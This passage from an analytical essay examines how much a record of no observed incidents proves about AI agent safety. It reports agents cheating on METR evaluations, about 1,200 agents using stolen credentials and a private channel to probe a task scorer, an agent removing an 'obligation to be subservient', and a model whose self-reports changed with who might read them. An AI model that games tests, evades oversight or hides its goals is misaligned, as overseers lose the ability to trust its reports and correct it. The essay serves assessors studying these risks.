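All these figures assume that the agent and the checking program stay the same. Researchers have extended the method to systems that change, so an old record can count toward a new version if assessors have reason to think the new version is an improvement. Assuming improvement is risky for AI models. While measuring the models' abilities, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although it used somewhat different procedures for the two.

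*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when test results may be correlated, failure-free runs eventually reduce confidence in a system under some conservative assumptions. Suppose an agent is either good, misbehaving at random once in 100,000 tasks, or bad, misbehaving on every task in 1% of environments and never elsewhere. All the testing takes place in one randomly chosen environment. The good agent has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 clean tasks but only a 0.005% chance of completing a million. The bad agent has a 99% chance in both cases, so a million clean tasks would be strong evidence that the agent is bad. Few real assessors would consider only these two possibilities, but a record cleaner than even a good agent would be expected to produce may mean that all the runs tested the same thing.

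An agent that acts strategically is a more serious problem because it has no fixed rate p. If it is waiting for a particular opportunity, its rate is zero until the opportunity arrives, and no amount of ordinary work would reveal it. Anthropic's point about earlier, clumsier failures is a reasonable answer if abilities grow gradually and the developer has searched earlier models' records well. Otherwise, the safety case needs an argument that holds even for a strategic agent, such as a demonstration that the agent is unable to cause the harm or a safeguard that it can't reach. The clean record should then be used only as evidence about ordinary mistakes.

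### What an assessor should ask

An assessor who receives a null result should first ask how much exposure it covers, counting opportunities for the particular misbehavior and different environments as well as total runs.

The assessor should then ask for the measured sensitivity of the whole search and whether the detector was running at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where detectors were not running. Those filters look for misuse by people rather than misbehavior by agents, but the same principle applies, since a lack of alerts from those chats would not be evidence that no misuse occurred.

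The record of no observed incidents should come from the same model, tools and permissions that the safety claim covers. If any of these differ, the developer should explain why the record still applies.

How much a null result shows also depends on who searched and who would have reported a problem. An AI reviewer from the same developer may share its blind spots, though it can still be useful. When Anthropic had Mythos 5 review one of its draft reports, the model first noted its conflict of interest, then called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published that criticism. If the people who would notice an incident could lose money or their jobs by reporting it, their silence is weaker evidence that no incident occurred.

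### Do agents pursue lasting goals of their own?

The most important claim of absence that the disclosures of 2026 did not refute is that no verified case shows an agent pursuing lasting goals beyond its task. A goal is lasting if it guides the agent across different tasks or persists after a task ends. As of early December 2026, no developer or outside investigator appears to have confirmed such a case. METR's *Progress Report*, which covers March to June, says that METR was not aware of agents outside artificial scenarios taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. In September, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in the incidents it examined.

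One disclosure comes close to contradicting the claim. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's incidents in September involved removing an "obligation to be subservient". An agent might remove such an obligation to finish a job with less interference, or because it wanted to remain free of control afterwards. Only the second motive would contradict the claim, and the quoted phrase alone doesn't establish it. The many episodes that the companies were still examining in the fall could also include a clearer case.

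The assessor's questions have mixed answers.

| Question | Answer for lasting goals |
|---|---|
| How much exposure? | A vast amount of work, but by a small number of different models, and few known situations in which a lasting goal would have made an obvious difference |
| What measured sensitivity? | Good results on models trained or instructed to misbehave, most of them older and weaker; unknown for capable models that hide their goals |
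| Same model and permissions? | No, because developers replace models and extend permissions every few months |
| Who searched? | Mostly the developers, with METR examining one OpenAI incident and agreeing to examine Anthropic's four |
| Who would have reported it? | Mostly the same developers, since outsiders can rarely see a model's reasoning |

Anthropic's February report describes exercises that tested the sensitivity of audits. Auditors identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged all four that had become subtly misaligned through training. An automated auditor working alone identified seven of the ten models that researchers had instructed to behave oddly. But only one of Anthropic's major exercises used a model whose bad trait researchers had worked extensively to hide, and that model was the much weaker Claude Haiku 3.5.

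The best evidence for the claim is the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents had a private channel, stolen credentials and several days without interference. If these models had wanted something beyond their tasks, this would have been a good time to pursue it. But METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the program that scored their tasks worked. They had already worked out how to produce the secret answers, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. That narrow and rather odd motive fits agents fixated on passing a test.

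Some agents, including ones that thought they had already seen too much to pass, risked failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the group. The agent that started the message board had a designated successor, which assigned work to hundreds of others. These projects extended beyond any single agent's run. A purely task-focused agent could still have behaved this way, because a general method of cheating would have helped every agent, even those that seemed disqualified. The evidence favors the task-focused explanation, but less clearly than it would if every agent had worked only for itself. The 1,200 agents also came from a few closely related models, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

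A more basic objection is that investigators infer goals largely from what models write, and an agent with lasting goals would have reason to hide them. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answer. Its statements about itself evidently depended on who might read them, though this doesn't show that it had a hidden goal.

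The claim is probably true of goals that agents pursue consistently and with little concealment, at least for models released by mid-2026. For well-hidden goals, the null result is much weaker evidence, and confidence has to come mainly from evidence that models lack the skill to hide them. The Decoder reports that METR has called for companies to log misbehavior systematically and for independent researchers to investigate or review the motives behind the worst cases. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and includes access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Such investigations would make a future finding of "none" more informative.

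### How much doubt is acceptable

A null result can be strong enough evidence for one decision and far too weak for another. Suppose an assessor, after considering all the evidence, puts a 2% probability on a model having a well-hidden lasting goal. The accounting firm could reasonably let the model move invoices, as long as it keeps a backup that no agent can change. At worst, the firm would lose a few days of work. A developer that let the same model write and review the code for monitoring its successors would take a 2% risk of losing its ability to detect the problem.

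Suppose the developer would accept a probability of only one in a million for that use. To get from 2% to that level by searching and finding nothing, the developer would need a search that missed such a model no more than about once in 20,000 times. To demonstrate that miss rate, the search would have to catch about 61,000 planted cases without a miss, all realistic enough to stand in for a model that is trying to hide. No developer has published anything close to that. Keeping the model away from the monitoring code would be far easier.
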